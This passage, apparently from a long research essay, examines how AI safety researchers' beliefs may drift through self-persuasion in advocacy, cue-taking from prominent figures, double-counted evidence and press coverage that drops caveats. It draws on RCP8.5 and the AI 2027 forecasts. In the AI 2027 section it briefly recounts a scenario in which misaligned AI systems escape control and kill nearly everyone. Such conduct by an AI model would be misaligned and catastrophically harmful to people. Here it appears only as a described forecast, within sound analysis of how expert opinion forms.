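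It is unclear whether dissonance caused the part that remained. Students who wrote against their own opinion felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted, as expected under dissonance theory. But those who felt this most ended up less favourable to the policy, and discomfort did not account for the difference between the groups. Vaidis and colleagues consider it plausible that the students simply persuaded themselves by thinking up reasons, though they also see the reported discomfort as some support for dissonance.

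Critics answered that the students told to write had still felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. In their reply, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) accept that this calls for some caution, but they point to nine earlier studies in which the "low choice" group felt even freer and the experimenters still claimed support for the theory. Many of the older experiments also had only 10 to 25 people in each group. The 1983 study on which Vaidis and colleagues based theirs had 30 participants altogether, and its effect of 2.40 standard deviations was implausibly large. Sleegers and colleagues do not think they have disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one procedure.

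The failed prediction matters for advocacy because it implied that a press officer who repeats an employer's line on instruction would be fairly safe from coming to believe it, while a volunteer who chose to campaign would be at risk. In the replication, following instructions did not protect people from self-persuasion.

### Repeating a claim without arguing for it

Repeating a claim may strengthen belief in it even without any argument. People tend to judge a statement truer because they have met it before, which psychologists call the "illusory truth effect". Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate the truth of plausible statements on a seven-point scale in three sessions, two weeks apart. The average rating of statements repeated in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of new statements stayed about the same. The usual explanation is that a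 familiar sentence is easier to process and that people take this ease as a sign of truth.

Knowing that a statement is false does not fully stop repetition from making it seem truer. Fazio and colleagues (2015) showed participants false statements that many of them could have corrected, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Repetition made these statements seem slightly truer, even to participants who gave the right answer when asked directly. The change was a fraction of a point on a six-point scale, so most of these participants would still have called the statements false.

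A spokesperson hears their own talking points more often than any listener does, so repetition is a plausible danger for someone who says in every interview that AI could kill everyone by 2030, or in every meeting that the real problem is foreign misuse. But the experiments on repetition used trivia that participants had little reason to think about. When researchers work out an estimate from evidence, they may rely less on how familiar a claim feels.

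### How much of this applies to AI safety

None of these experiments used AI safety researchers, and the most important difference may be whom the researchers are addressing. A researcher who softens the message for an official they consider uninformed is like a Cologne student writing for someone whose judgement they don't trust, and might repeat the softer message for years without coming to believe it. This fits the executives and senior researchers Jacob Coxon described, who try to sound sensible in the press and admit their fear in private. Their private fear is evidence against any strong form of self-persuasion, although nobody knows how afraid they would be if they had never given those interviews.

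However, a biosecurity adviser who knows far more about pathogens than the researcher briefing them has authority on that part of the subject, and a room full of legislative staff who all think extinction is far-fetched may have some too. Relationships also change. *Adjusting shared reality*, by Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins, reports that speakers' memories changed as their personal connection with the audience changed. An official who begins as a sceptical stranger and becomes an ally could therefore come to influence the researcher more.

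Respected colleagues are the audience most likely to produce the effect. Oliver Habryka complained, for example, that people doing outreach to machine-learning researchers reshaped arguments about alignment to suit the format of machine-learning papers. These people trusted their audience's technical judgement, and the subject was unsettled enough to allow more than one reading. By the same reasoning, writing a forum post for people who are already alarmed might make the author more alarmed.

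Prior knowledge should help researchers resist self-persuasion, but probably more on some questions than others. Experienced debaters were less biased than inexperienced ones about facts, but not about the strength of their case. An AI safety researcher can look up whether a model passed a particular test, but must judge the chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction without past cases to check against. If self-persuasion works on researchers as it did on debaters, it should affect their overall risk estimates and their sense of which threat models are strongest more than their knowledge of test results.

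Most simplified messages about AI safety are also closer to the speaker's own beliefs than the arguments the experimenters asked for. The students argued for higher fees, which they opposed, and many debaters had to defend a side they would not have picked. A researcher who talks about bioweapons and leaves out loss of control usually believes everything they say. They have less inconsistency to feel uncomfortable about, so any wish to resolve it should be weaker. But they still search for arguments on only one side, which could make bioweapons come to mind first when they choose a new project.

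The longest delay before measurement in these studies of arguing and audience tuning was two weeks, and most measurements came within minutes or hours. Opinion changes produced in experiments usually wear off, but sometimes a message gains influence because people forget their reason for discounting it before they forget the message. A researcher who once left a condition out of a briefing to save time might remember the claim and forget the condition.

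The effects of repeated advocacy could also add up. Debaters switch topics every round and often switch sides, whereas a campaigner may defend the same position for ten years. The effect must level off somewhere, because if every briefing shifted beliefs as much as one debate does, a few dozen would push any belief to certainty. Schwardmann and colleagues say it is an open question how such long-lasting persuasion goals influence beliefs. Between briefings, researchers also see new results and argue with people who disagree. The debating evidence suggests that a position lasts while the person keeps arguing for it, which would put full-time advocates at greater risk than researchers who give an occasional interview.

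Safety work most resembles the tournaments when the employer chooses the position and the writer has to find reasons for it. A policy officer with one afternoon to draft a response to a government consultation is in much the same situation as a debater with 15 minutes to prepare. So is a company researcher who has to defend the company's responsible scaling policy in public. Explaining alignment to admired machine-learning researchers is closer to the Cologne experiments, and so is writing a grant proposal for a funder whose judgement the applicant respects. Someone who briefs legislators twice a year and otherwise tests models is much less exposed to self-persuasion, because what they told the legislators doesn't affect the results of the next test.

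## Taking cues from respected people in the field

A researcher who never gives interviews can still pick up the field's public message from colleagues who do. Suppose a well-known figure says on a podcast that AI will probably escape human control within ten years. A researcher who hears this may raise their own estimate without looking into the question. This is cue-taking if they adopt the view only because a leader or group they trust holds it, without weighing the reasons. If they know they are relying on someone else's judgement and choose how much weight to give it, they are deferring.

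Most research on cue-taking is about voters. A voter has less at stake in being right about a pension reform than a researcher has in choosing what to work on. But political scientists can interview thousands of voters before and after a leader speaks, and can sometimes choose at random what the leader says.

### Why voters follow politicians

The standard account comes from the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. Zaller argues that people rarely have fixed opinions on specific issues and instead construct an answer when asked, mostly from the ideas that come to mind most easily. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare break the process into three steps. First, people receive political information, and those who follow politics receive more of it. They then accept or reject it depending on their existing leanings. When they have to give an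 opinion, they sample from what they have accepted, and the most prominent ideas are most likely to come up.

In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) says that people who face a confusing number of issues often adopt the positions of the political figures they most trust. Well-informed people seem to do this too. Among the best-informed quarter of American voters in a 2008 survey, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of those who didn't want higher taxes. Tax policy has no obvious bearing on abortion, so Zaller suspects that many of these voters took both opinions from the same political side. Zaller admits, though, that a single survey can't rule out that they reasoned for themselves from shared values.

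Gabriel Lenz tackled this problem in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) by interviewing the same people repeatedly during election campaigns. As Lenz explains in YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists*, voters usually chose a candidate for some other reason, such as the state of the economy, and then adopted that candidate's policies. Lenz found this in American, British, Canadian and Dutch elections. Similarly, in a 2012 poll, 74% of people who thought abortion should always be legal approved of Barack Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, compared with 14% of those who thought it should never be legal. Lenz found no such pattern among the roughly 40% who did not know which candidate was more supportive of abortion rights. They probably had the same range of values as everyone else, but they did not know whose opinions to copy.

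People may not hold these borrowed opinions very strongly. Zaller points out that the voters Lenz studied gave them little weight when voting, and asks whether they were only professing to agree with the party. A researcher could likewise repeat a famous colleague's timeline but plan their own work around a different one. If researchers do this, a survey of opinions alone would overstate how much leaders influence the field.

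### Letters from legislators and a change of policy in Denmark

A candidate in a debate gives a position and the arguments for it together, so it is hard to know which persuades people. Broockman and Butler (2017) separated the two in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, working with eight Democratic state legislators in the American Midwest. They surveyed voters in each district, and the legislators then wrote official letters about issues on which the recipients did not already agree with them. The researchers randomly assigned which letter each voter got. A week later, they asked for the voters' opinions again in a telephone survey that did not mention the experiment.

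In the first study, one legislator wrote to about half of 1,146 voters and sent the rest nothing. Voters who were sent a letter were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with the legislator on the issue it discussed.

In the second study, the other seven legislators sent three kinds of letter. One described the services of the legislator's office and took no position. A short policy letter stated a position with almost no justification. For a state-run pension plan, for example, it said only that workers should have support in retirement and that the plan would do many of them good. A long policy letter gave proper reasons, such as the success of the state's existing scheme for government employees. Broockman and Butler scored voters' opinions from 0 for disagreement to 1 for agreement, with 0.5 for undecided. The short letters moved opinions 0.039 towards the legislator's position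 and the long ones 0.022. The effect of the long letters was not statistically distinguishable from zero or from the effect of the short ones.

The extra arguments therefore made no detectable difference. Voters also thought no worse of a legislator who had taken a position they opposed. Many of them may not have read the arguments, but in that case they changed their minds without them. The effects were small, the researchers measured them after only a week, and fewer than half of the original participants answered the second survey.

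Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, found a larger effect in Denmark. After the financial crisis, they guessed that Danish parties would soon have to propose welfare cuts. They asked a panel of citizens about a range of possible cuts before any party had suggested them, and interviewed the same people five times in 2010 and 2011. The centre-right government then took up two of these cuts. It reduced the maximum period of unemployment benefit from four years to two, and later the prime minister used a New Year's speech to propose abolishing a popular early retirement scheme.

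According to Aarhus BSS's *When parties change their position, voters follow*, average support for the benefit cut rose from 0.57 to 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1, among voters of the two parties that had changed position. Support for abolishing early retirement rose from 0.69 to 0.87 among voters of the prime minister's party. Voters of other parties kept their opinions, so the economic news is unlikely to have changed everybody's mind. In both cases, support rose about 15 points more than it did among similar citizens whose party had not moved. The averages were above the midpoint from the start, but Slothuus and Bisgaard report that the parties also won over supporters who had opposed the cuts.

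The Danish parties had much more influence than the American legislators, who were barely known to many of their constituents. In WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters' minds, study shows* (2014), Butler predicted larger effects for prominent politicians such as the president. Danish voters could also hear their party's arguments, so they may not have been taking cues in the strict sense. Slothuus thinks the parties mostly informed their voters rather than getting them to follow blindly.

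Nemčok, Wass and Vesa (2025), in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, found the same thing in Finland under a centre-left government, which suggests that the effect wasn't simply due to centre-right voters being ready for welfare cuts. In December 2020 the government ended a benefit that had supported older workers who lost their jobs until they retired. Most of its voters had opposed this, but they became considerably more supportive between September and February. The change was as large among left-wing supporters as among others, and their personal economic interest in the reform made no difference.

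Ordinary news coverage seems to have less influence. In *The effect of real-news party cues*, Skytte (2025) took 70 real articles about policy proposals and prepared two versions of each, one with and one without the passages that revealed where the parties stood. Among 12,177 Americans, these passages had mostly modest effects on opinion. A passing mention late in an article is a much weaker signal than a prime minister's speech. This suggests that AI safety researchers would notice a leading figure's abrupt change of position far more than another newspaper quotation.

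### Arguments still work when the leader disagrees

If people only followed leaders, a good argument against their leader's position would not persuade them. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested this with more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden. Each participant gave opinions on five of 24 policy issues. Before giving each opinion, they saw their leader's position, a message with evidence and arguments against it, both, or neither. For example, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, some Trump voters saw a message about a Senate report which found that techniques like waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence. Some of these voters also learned that Trump had endorsed waterboarding.

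The leader's position influenced people, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments were about as persuasive when people knew that their leader disagreed as when they didn't. People apparently treated the leader's view and the arguments as separate pieces of information and used both. Brailey and Kelly, in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, repeated the analysis in several ways and reached the same result.

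This counts against the most pessimistic version of the worry, that AI safety researchers ignore evidence once a respected person has spoken. A junior researcher with a good argument for longer timelines should still be able to shift the views of colleagues who admire someone with short timelines, though perhaps not enough to cancel that person's influence.

More information can also weaken that influence directly. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments and found that party cues had less effect on people who had read about the policy itself. Making people think harder without giving them this information did not reduce the effect. If researchers are similar, telling them to think for themselves will do little unless they can see the reasoning behind a claim. A strategic simplification often removes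 this reasoning, so its audience has to rely more on the speaker's reputation.

### Whether experts are immune

Joshua Kertzer (2022) collected experiments on both ordinary citizens and political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, report that the two groups reacted differently to only 19 of 162 experimental treatments, after a correction for the number of comparisons. At first sight, this suggests that elites are about as easy to influence as anyone else.

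But two groups will also look alike if an experiment affects neither. Guntermann and Lenz set aside treatments that were not real tests, combined similar ones, and found that only 28 had clearly affected the public and only 30 had clearly affected the elites. The groups differed in 43% of the cases where the public had reacted and in 63% of those where the elites had. These percentages are probably too high, because selecting cases where one group reacted strongly also selects for chance differences between the groups. They also do not show which group was easier to influence.

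Kertzer's other comparison covered 1,504 foreign policy questions that surveys asked both elites and the public between 1975 and 2018. Before Kertzer adjusted for demographic characteristics, the correlation between the two groups' opinions was as low as 0.38. Afterward, it was between 0.76 and 0.90, depending on the year. Kertzer concludes, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think* (2020), that many of the gaps in attitudes are due to "basic compositional differences" rather than the elites' expertise. Experts may therefore disagree with the public because of who becomes an expert. This is relevant to AI safety because many people in the field came to it through the same few intellectual movements.

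More recently, Curtis Bram ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public. All three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance.

The evidence does not show that experts are immune to cues, or that they are as susceptible as voters. Kertzer's elites answered questions about politics in general, whereas a researcher judging an alignment method may have spent years on the subject. In Zaller's model, hearing far more from the field's leaders than an outsider does would expose that researcher to more influence, but knowing more about the subject would help them resist it. If Tappin and Mckay's result carries over, this knowledge should protect them best on questions they have studied themselves. An interpretability researcher, who studies the internal workings of AI models, may have no special knowledge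 of how governments would respond to a dangerous model, and might follow a well-known colleague on that question as readily as a voter follows a party.

### How one experiment becomes four

Even careful people can go wrong if they do not know where their colleagues' opinions came from. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI company will lose control of one of its models within five years. In odds, this is 1 to 9. Then somebody publishes an experiment with a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning that its result is twice as likely if the company will lose control as if it will not. The researcher should multiply the odds by 2:

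(1/9) × 2 = 2/9, which is a probability of 2/11, or 18%.

Now suppose the researcher has not seen the experiment. Over the next month, four colleagues say that they have become more worried, and each sounds as though they have a good reason. The researcher takes these as four separate pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2:

(1/9) × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16/9, which is a probability of 16/25, or 64%.

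An estimate of 64% would be correct if the four colleagues had run four independent experiments, but if they had all read the same paper, the right answer is still 18%. The researcher would do the same arithmetic in both cases and can't tell from the colleagues' tone of voice which one applies, so the only way to find out is to ask them why they changed their minds.

A related problem can arise even if everyone makes the best use of what they know. Imagine researchers take turns saying publicly, yes or no, whether AI will escape human control. They start with even odds, and each has one piece of private evidence that points the right way two times in three. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they go with their own. The first two speakers therefore say what their own evidence suggests. Suppose both say yes. The third should also say yes, even if their own evidence points to no, because two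 pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth learns nothing from the third's answer, so they and everyone after them are in the same position as the third.

This is an information cascade, in which people copy earlier judgements, so the agreement of many people reflects the evidence of only a few. With these numbers, a long line of researchers will end up copying the wrong answer one time in five. If a hundred researchers had each relied only on their own evidence, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

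The cascade depends on each person saying only "yes" without describing their evidence. If the first two speakers had described theirs, the third could have added their own, and the fourth could have used all three pieces. The 2023 extinction statement has the same weakness. A reader who takes each new signature as another reason to worry does not know how much evidence is behind it, or whether the person signed after looking at who else had.

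### Whom people defer to about timelines

In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, answered a survey about whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Sam, who wrote up the results, and McCaffary, who worked on the data, counted how often each name came up. They also grouped people whose forecasts relied on similar assumptions, including a cluster around Open Philanthropy.

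The most revealing evidence is a comment under the results. The commenter suspected that they had answered "inside view", forecasting jargon for an opinion based on one's own understanding of a subject. On reflection, they thought they had picked up much of this view from a group of people they spent time with. They traced it to two well-known forecasters. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, had given dates of around 2040 or 2050, and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, had spoken of five or seven years. The commenter said they would have given these forecasts less weight if they were hearing them for the first time. They also noticed from the survey that those around them were deferring to the same few people.

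The commenter was double counting. They had met the same two forecasts repeatedly in other people's opinions and had begun to experience them as their own view. Cotra probably hoped to avoid this by asking readers not to share a draft forecast too freely, since a date easily circulates without the model behind it.

The survey is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Anyone who saw the advertisement could answer, and people who think a lot about deference were probably more likely to. The organisers did not ask why respondents deferred to the people they named. A commenter on Sam's post suspected that respondents would exaggerate how much they thought for themselves, even anonymously, because admitting to having no view of one's own is uncomfortable. The answers also date from just before ChatGPT's release, when there were far fewer well-known commentators on AI timelines.

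The survey also doesn't show feedback from the public message. Neither forecaster had obviously adjusted their dates for an audience, so the commenter had absorbed a sincere opinion second-hand. Feedback would require people to absorb a strategic simplification in the same way. A test like the Danish one could detect this. It would involve interviewing the same researchers before and after a leading figure changed their public message for tactical reasons, and comparing those who admire that person with those who don't. The main difficulty would be finding a two-month period without important AI developments, since these could also change the researchers' views.

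### When deference helps and when it does harm

It makes little sense for every AI safety researcher to work out their own timeline. Someone who tests models for hacking ability has no time to study chip production, and would probably make a worse forecast than a specialist. Borrowing the specialist's estimate is reasonable if the specialist knows more and has said what they really think, and if the borrower counts the estimate only once. A commenter on the survey contrasted its results with the approach of Epoch, a research group that studies AI trends. Epoch had given more weight than the respondents to the forecasting group Samotsvety and the prediction platform Metaculus, and less to Cotra. Readers could see Epoch's weights and judge whether they were right.

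Borrowed estimates cause harm when people pass them on as their own. If a researcher says "I'd guess 2035" when that estimate comes mostly from Cotra, they appear to be an independent source, and listeners may count Cotra's view twice. Adding "but that's mostly Cotra" would warn them not to. Researchers could also keep two estimates, one from their own evidence and one that takes account of everyone else's. They could plan their work around the second and give the first when someone wants their independent view.

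A leader's private estimate can spread through a field and mislead it, but a public simplification is likely to do more damage. A colleague who hears an estimate in private can ask which disasters it covers or what would have to happen first, while the thousands of people who hear a simplified version in an interview cannot. Those listeners also hear it at about the same time, so when they later talk to one another, everyone seems to have reached the same conclusion.

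Researchers who take cues from a respected colleague's public statements also pick up whatever the colleague adjusted for the audience. Zaller observed something similar in politics, where the cues politicians give partly reflect what they expect the public to want.

The earlier example can show how a slanted message combines with counting the same evidence more than once. A leader now presents the evidence as weaker or stronger than it is, but its likelihood ratio is still 2, so the right answer is still 18%.

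| How strong the leader makes the evidence sound | Counted once | Counted four times |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring (ratio of 0.5) | 5% | under 1% |
| Understated (1.5) | 14% | 36% |
| Accurate (2) | 18% | 64% |
| Overstated (4) | 31% | 97% |

In this example, repetition does more harm than the leader's slant. A listener who counts an understated warning four times ends up with an estimate twice as high as it should be. Researchers in a field could therefore play down the danger in public and still become too alarmed. Repetition makes people too calm only if the leader sounds so relaxed that listeners take the message as good news.

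Listening to more leaders does not necessarily solve the problem. If the errors in ten leaders' private estimates are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the average may be quite good. But if all ten have softened their public statements for the same nervous officials, the average of those statements will be softened too. A researcher who wants to know what the ten think would do better to ask each of them privately, before they have heard one another's answers.

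## Press coverage, scenarios and graphs that lose their caveats

Researchers can't ask a colleague privately about every result outside their specialty, so they often rely on a news story, a podcast or a chart somebody has posted. Suppose a team finds that an AI model can finish certain programming tasks under certain conditions, and lists the conditions in its paper. A press officer leaves out most of them, and a journalist leaves out the rest. A researcher in a neighbouring field reads the story and mentions the finding in the introduction to a technical paper, citing the original paper. The finding without its conditions now looks as if a specialist has checked it. A new member of the original team may first read it there, and by then repetition may also have made it seem truer.

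Some caveats disappear before a study reaches journalists. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University compared 462 press releases on health research from British universities with the original papers and the resulting news stories. About a third of the releases made a stronger claim about cause and effect than the paper had. When a release exaggerated the causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it had not. Researchers normally approve these releases, so the people who know a study best often accept the removal of its caveats.

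### How popular accounts could make experts more certain

Ludwik Fleck, a Polish microbiologist, argued in *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935) that popular science affects experts too. He divided a field into an inner circle of specialists and wider circles of people who know its results at second hand. Specialists are tentative when they write for one another, but for everyone else they leave out the disputes and use firm statements and vivid images. "Certainty, simplicity, vividness originate in popular knowledge," Fleck wrote. Every specialist is an outsider to most of science, and so gets a general picture of the world, and an idea of what good knowledge looks like, from popular accounts.

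Fleck's main example was the Wassermann reaction, a blood test for syphilis. The first results were poor, yet researchers persisted, partly because people had believed for centuries that syphilis spoiled the blood and now wanted a test that would prove it. In this case the popular idea helped, since the test became useful. Fleck's account describes one way public expectations can keep a research programme going, though a single history can't establish what the researchers would have done without the popular idea.

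The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a related pattern among people who worked on American nuclear missiles. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), MacKenzie interviewed engineers who designed and tested guidance systems, and they knew many reasons to doubt the official accuracy figures. People who preferred bombers to missiles also doubted the figures. The most confident were those in between, who were committed to the missiles and used the figures but had not produced them. MacKenzie drew this as a curve of uncertainty with a dip in the middle, called the "certainty trough". The curve is a sketch based on the interviews, not on measurements.

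The people who build a model are not always the most aware of its weaknesses. Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who studied American climate modellers, reported in 2005 that some of them were less alert to their models' weaknesses than other atmospheric scientists who compared the models with observations. These modellers may have become attached to what they had built.

In AI safety, the people in MacKenzie's trough would be those who regularly use test results but don't run the tests, such as a grantmaker deciding which project is urgent or a policy officer who needs a figure for a briefing. Both are close enough to the work to count as insiders, so others in the field may trust their confidence.

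### What a newspaper strike revealed

It is hard to measure whether press coverage influences scientists, because journalists tend to choose important papers, which scientists would have noticed anyway. In 1991, David Phillips and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing *New England Journal of Medicine* articles that the *New York Times* had covered with similar ones that it had not. The covered articles received 73% more citations in scientific papers in the first year, and were cited more in each of the ten years the researchers checked.

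During a twelve-week strike in 1978, the *Times* produced an "edition of record" for its archives but did not distribute it to the public. Its journalists still chose medical articles to cover, but those articles received no more citations than the ones they passed over. If covered articles usually received more citations only because journalists were good at spotting important research, the articles chosen during the strike should have received more too. The coverage itself therefore seems to have caused much of the usual difference, though the strike was short and the journalists chose few articles during it, so the comparison is not very precise.

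The result is about attention, since a citation counts the same whether a scientist is building on a paper, attacking it or filling out an introduction. Phillips and colleagues did not study whether the *Times* had dropped any caveats, or whether the scientists who cited the papers had picked up a simplified version. Still, attention affects what people work on. If coverage of one AI danger leads more researchers to read and cite papers about it, the field's priorities could change even if nobody's estimate of the danger does.

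Scientists can also lose caveats on their own. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced a claim about the causes of a muscle disease through 242 papers. Authors mostly ignored the studies that weakened the claim, and some cited a hypothesis as if it were a fact. So if an AI safety paper leaves out a condition, press coverage is only one possible cause.

### The climate scenario that became "business as usual"

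The best-documented case of specialists using a scenario without its original meaning comes from climate research. RCP8.5 is one of four standard pathways that researchers developed around 2010 so that climate models could start from the same assumptions. The number means that by 2100 human activity adds 8.5 watts of warming to each square metre of the Earth's surface. The pathway assumes a large population, slow improvements in technology and very heavy coal use. Its designers chose it to represent the high end of published scenarios for a world without climate policy.

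It was also the only one of the four pathways without any climate policy, which made it the obvious choice for researchers who wanted to compare action with inaction. Many called it "business as usual". Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie, two persistent critics of this habit, found thousands of academic papers that linked the scenario with that phrase. Most readers take "business as usual" as a forecast of what will happen if we carry on as we are. The designers, however, had described a world with unusually high population and energy demand as well as no climate policy.

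In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting RCP8.5 as the likely outcome. They pointed out that it required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, which exceeded some estimates of recoverable coal. It led to almost 5°C of warming, whereas policies at the time were expected to lead to around 3°C. They still considered the scenario useful for studying severe risks, as long as its users described it as a high-end case.

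Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year. Warming depends mostly on the total carbon dioxide released over time, and the total since 2005 was within 1% of the scenario's figure. They also argued that RCP8.5 was the closest of the four pathways to expected emissions through mid-century, and that its emissions in 2100 were still plausible. Hausfather and Peters replied that this match relied on high assumed emissions from deforestation and other land use, and that the scenario's fossil fuel emissions were already well above what energy analysts expected.

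The past match to within 1% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the pathways had had little time to diverge. The dispute over "business as usual" is mainly about the second half of the century, when the extra coal would matter most. Schwalm and colleagues have a better case for using RCP8.5 to plan for the next few decades than to forecast 2100.

Later assessments have mostly supported Hausfather and Peters. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, considered emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 unlikely, given developments in energy. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next international round of climate modelling, went further and called such emissions implausible. Very high warming remains possible even with lower emissions, because the climate could respond more strongly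 than expected.

Here the misleading label appears in the specialists' own papers, so it clearly wasn't only a public misunderstanding. But the specialists need not have picked it up from the press. The scenario's designers had used the words "business as usual" in 2011, and the choice of pathways encouraged others to do the same. Many of the people who used the label studied crops, ice or oceans and probably knew little about coal markets, which fits Fleck's idea that every specialist is a layperson in the next field. It is less clear what they believed, since a biologist can copy "business as usual" from earlier papers without having any opinion about how much coal the world will burn.

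### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario with a year in its name, has caused similar confusion in AI. Published in April 2025, it describes in detail how AI systems almost fully automate programming early in 2027 and then improve themselves until they far exceed human abilities, all within about a year. In the ending that the authors thought more likely, these systems are misaligned and kill nearly everyone in 2030. When the scenario came out, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and was running the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group.

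When the team began writing, 2027 was also roughly Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought there was a 50% chance of AI reaching this level. By the time they published, his median had moved to 2028. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept the year because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely one, and because it would have been "annoying to change". Alexander and others on the team had later medians, and he suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Eli Lifland, who worked on the forecasts, also said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that moving everything to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

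The most likely year and the median can be years apart. Imagine a forecaster who gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 45% spread thinly over all later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. "AI 2027" would accurately name this forecaster's most likely year, but few people who saw only the title would guess that the forecaster thought there was a 72% chance that 2027 would end without AGI.

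This is a fair criticism of the title, and the introduction made the problem worse by calling the scenario "our best guess" about the impact of superhuman AI. The authors had stressed their uncertainty in several places, but they waited until November 2025 to add a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median estimates were later. A title without a date would have avoided the problem, though it might have attracted fewer readers. Lifland said in the interview that they had wanted a wide audience and that a story feels more real than an abstract argument.

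AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, gives its authors' own dated estimates. They use "AGI" to mean AI that can match the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work.

| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
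| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The AI Futures Project wrote the post to correct articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror, which had reported that Kokotajlo was pushing back his estimated date for humanity's possible destruction. Some of the articles implied that the team had once been confident about 2027. Several also compared the old scenario's most likely year with a different kind of figure from a new forecasting model, and attributed the model's default output to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's assumptions. The project accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

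Nine months after the correction, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2034 that January. It had actually moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 since the scenario came out, a shift of less than three years, not seven. Press coverage first overstated the authors' certainty and then how far they had pushed back their forecasts. Someone who followed the story only in the news could have become too alarmed in 2025 and too relaxed in 2026.

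By then the forecasts were also moving earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is a system good enough that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August the AI Futures Project again moved its dates slightly earlier and judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

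The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would prefer a workforce of only AI researchers to the world's best human team working without AI. The group also put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The post's full title says the "intelligence explosion" looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all".

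Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

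METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, a doubling implies an AI contribution of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times, but METR's full range implies anything from 1.2 to 2.4 times. METR also reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative, so other researchers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Lifland and colleagues included METR's range in their post and warned that their quickly written analysis might contain errors, but someone who remembers only "2027 after all" will have lost all these caveats.

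There is plenty of evidence that the public and journalists misunderstood *AI 2027*, but very little that it misled specialists. The AI Futures Project says that people other than the journalists also had trouble following how its views had changed, but it doesn't say who they were. The scenario's authors heard and repeated the title more than anyone. If the title had changed their beliefs, their median forecasts should have moved towards 2027 or at least stayed close to it. Instead, the forecasts moved away in the nine months after publication and moved back only after a surprising measurement.

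The most direct evidence of social influence is from before the scenario came out. In mid-2024, Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035. Lifland later forgot exactly why, but thought it was at least partly due to spending time around people with shorter timelines. This may not have been a mistake, since those people may have had good arguments. But the written record can't fully explain why a professional forecaster changed this estimate, and the influence came through personal contact rather than the press.

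### METR's graph

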